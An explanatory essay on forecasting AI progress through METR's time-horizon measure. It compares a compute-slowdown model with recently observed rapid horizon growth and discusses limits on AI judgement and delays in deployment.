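METR defines an AI model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. If that trend simply continued from OpenAI's o1 model, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, AI would be doing month-long tasks about 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029. The researchers expected limits on compute to slow the trend "somewhat", and more investment in algorithms to partly offset this.

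Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to calculate the size of the effect. They start from

horizon growth = ε × (growth in training compute + growth in software efficiency)

where all growth rates are logarithmic and ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. They then assume that software progress depends only on the compute used for experiments. After a while, software efficiency then grows at a fixed multiple, m, of the growth in that compute. If compute for experiments and for training grow together,

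horizon growth = ε × (1 + m) × growth in compute

so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε stays constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the horizon, and 95% after they corrected for how well developers had balanced each model's size with its training data. They estimated ε at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains seemed to shrink for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

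The projection bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays AI's one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033, or by seven years if AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the gains from compute shrink at larger scales, even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

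All these delays depend on the assumption that software progress follows compute, which rules out a software-only explosion. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and also tried adding human researchers to their model. The number of researchers at OpenAI has been growing 1.6-fold a year. With researchers included, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Automated researchers could multiply much faster than human staff, which would change the result more.

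Their first equation doesn't need the assumption, so it can show how much depends on the assumption. The table gives the horizon's doubling time in the earlier case where power and training time stop growing, so that compute grows only as fast as energy efficiency. The first row sets m at about 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues take from an earlier article by Ho and Whitfill. The other two rows use rates of software progress from earlier studies.

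| Software progress | Original pace of Koomey's law | Slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| Follows compute | 21 months | 35 months |
| 1.57-fold a year regardless | 21 months | 26 months |
| 3-fold a year regardless | 12 months | 13 months |

With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in software, the same equation gives a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the historical trend. Once power stops growing, the slowdown in Koomey's law slows AI progress a lot if software progress depends on compute, but very little if software improves threefold a year regardless of compute.

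### How the forecasts compare with the record

The horizon has since grown much faster than any of these calculations implied. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. At the current pace, it would reach a working month of 167 hours after another 2.6 doublings, in about September 2027. That is about two years earlier than the forecast that assumed no compute slowdown.

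This is hard to reconcile with the strict version of Whitfill and colleagues' model. In that version, the horizon can grow twice as fast only if compute does too, and growth in training compute hasn't sped up. With ε at 0.45 and compute growing fivefold a year, software would have to improve roughly 30-fold a year for the horizon to double every 3.6 months.

Alternatively, ε may have changed. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from models that predate most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could expand this training very quickly at first because it used so little of their compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier 2026 analysis of METR's data, therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. METR's November figures show no slowdown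 yet, but METR changed its tasks, which makes old and new horizons harder to compare.

Broader measures have also risen quickly. Epoch AI's capability index has gone up about 14 points a year since the appearance of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that research productivity doubles with every eight-point gain, so 14 points a year would mean nearly two doublings annually.

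Much of this progress is in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three measures but noted that they mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted. Judgement has improved less. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes this kind of judgement, and the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model depend on it.

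The record counts against the simplest hardware argument, that AI can improve only as fast as computers become more efficient. Efficiency has grown more slowly for about 25 years, yet nearly all the progress in modern AI has happened in that time. If the slowdown had set AI's pace, the horizon could not have grown from an hour to more than a day in 20 months while chips became perhaps 1.6 to 1.75 times as efficient.

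But the same record can't show how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing, because software has always improved while compute was growing. Davidson points out that progress could be much slower without larger training runs if many new algorithms work only at larger scales. He adds that METR's failure to find a coming bottleneck at Anthropic is some evidence against this, though Anthropic's compute was still growing at the time.

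### From capability to effects

Takeoff models mostly forecast what AI could do, which may be far ahead of what people use it for. Davidson counts a task as one AI can "readily" automate if companies could profitably automate it within a year by making it a priority. He leaves out delays in deploying AI, so the economic effects would come later than in his model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that these delays will determine how quickly AI transforms society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think such obstacles could be reduced, and they want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some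 of the testing and how regulators could work faster.

On this view, hospitals would take years to benefit even if chips doubled in efficiency every year. The argument applies less to AI research itself, because an AI company can adopt its own tools without waiting for regulators or customers. Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason for doubt there, because most tests of automated research use tasks with easily checked answers. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.
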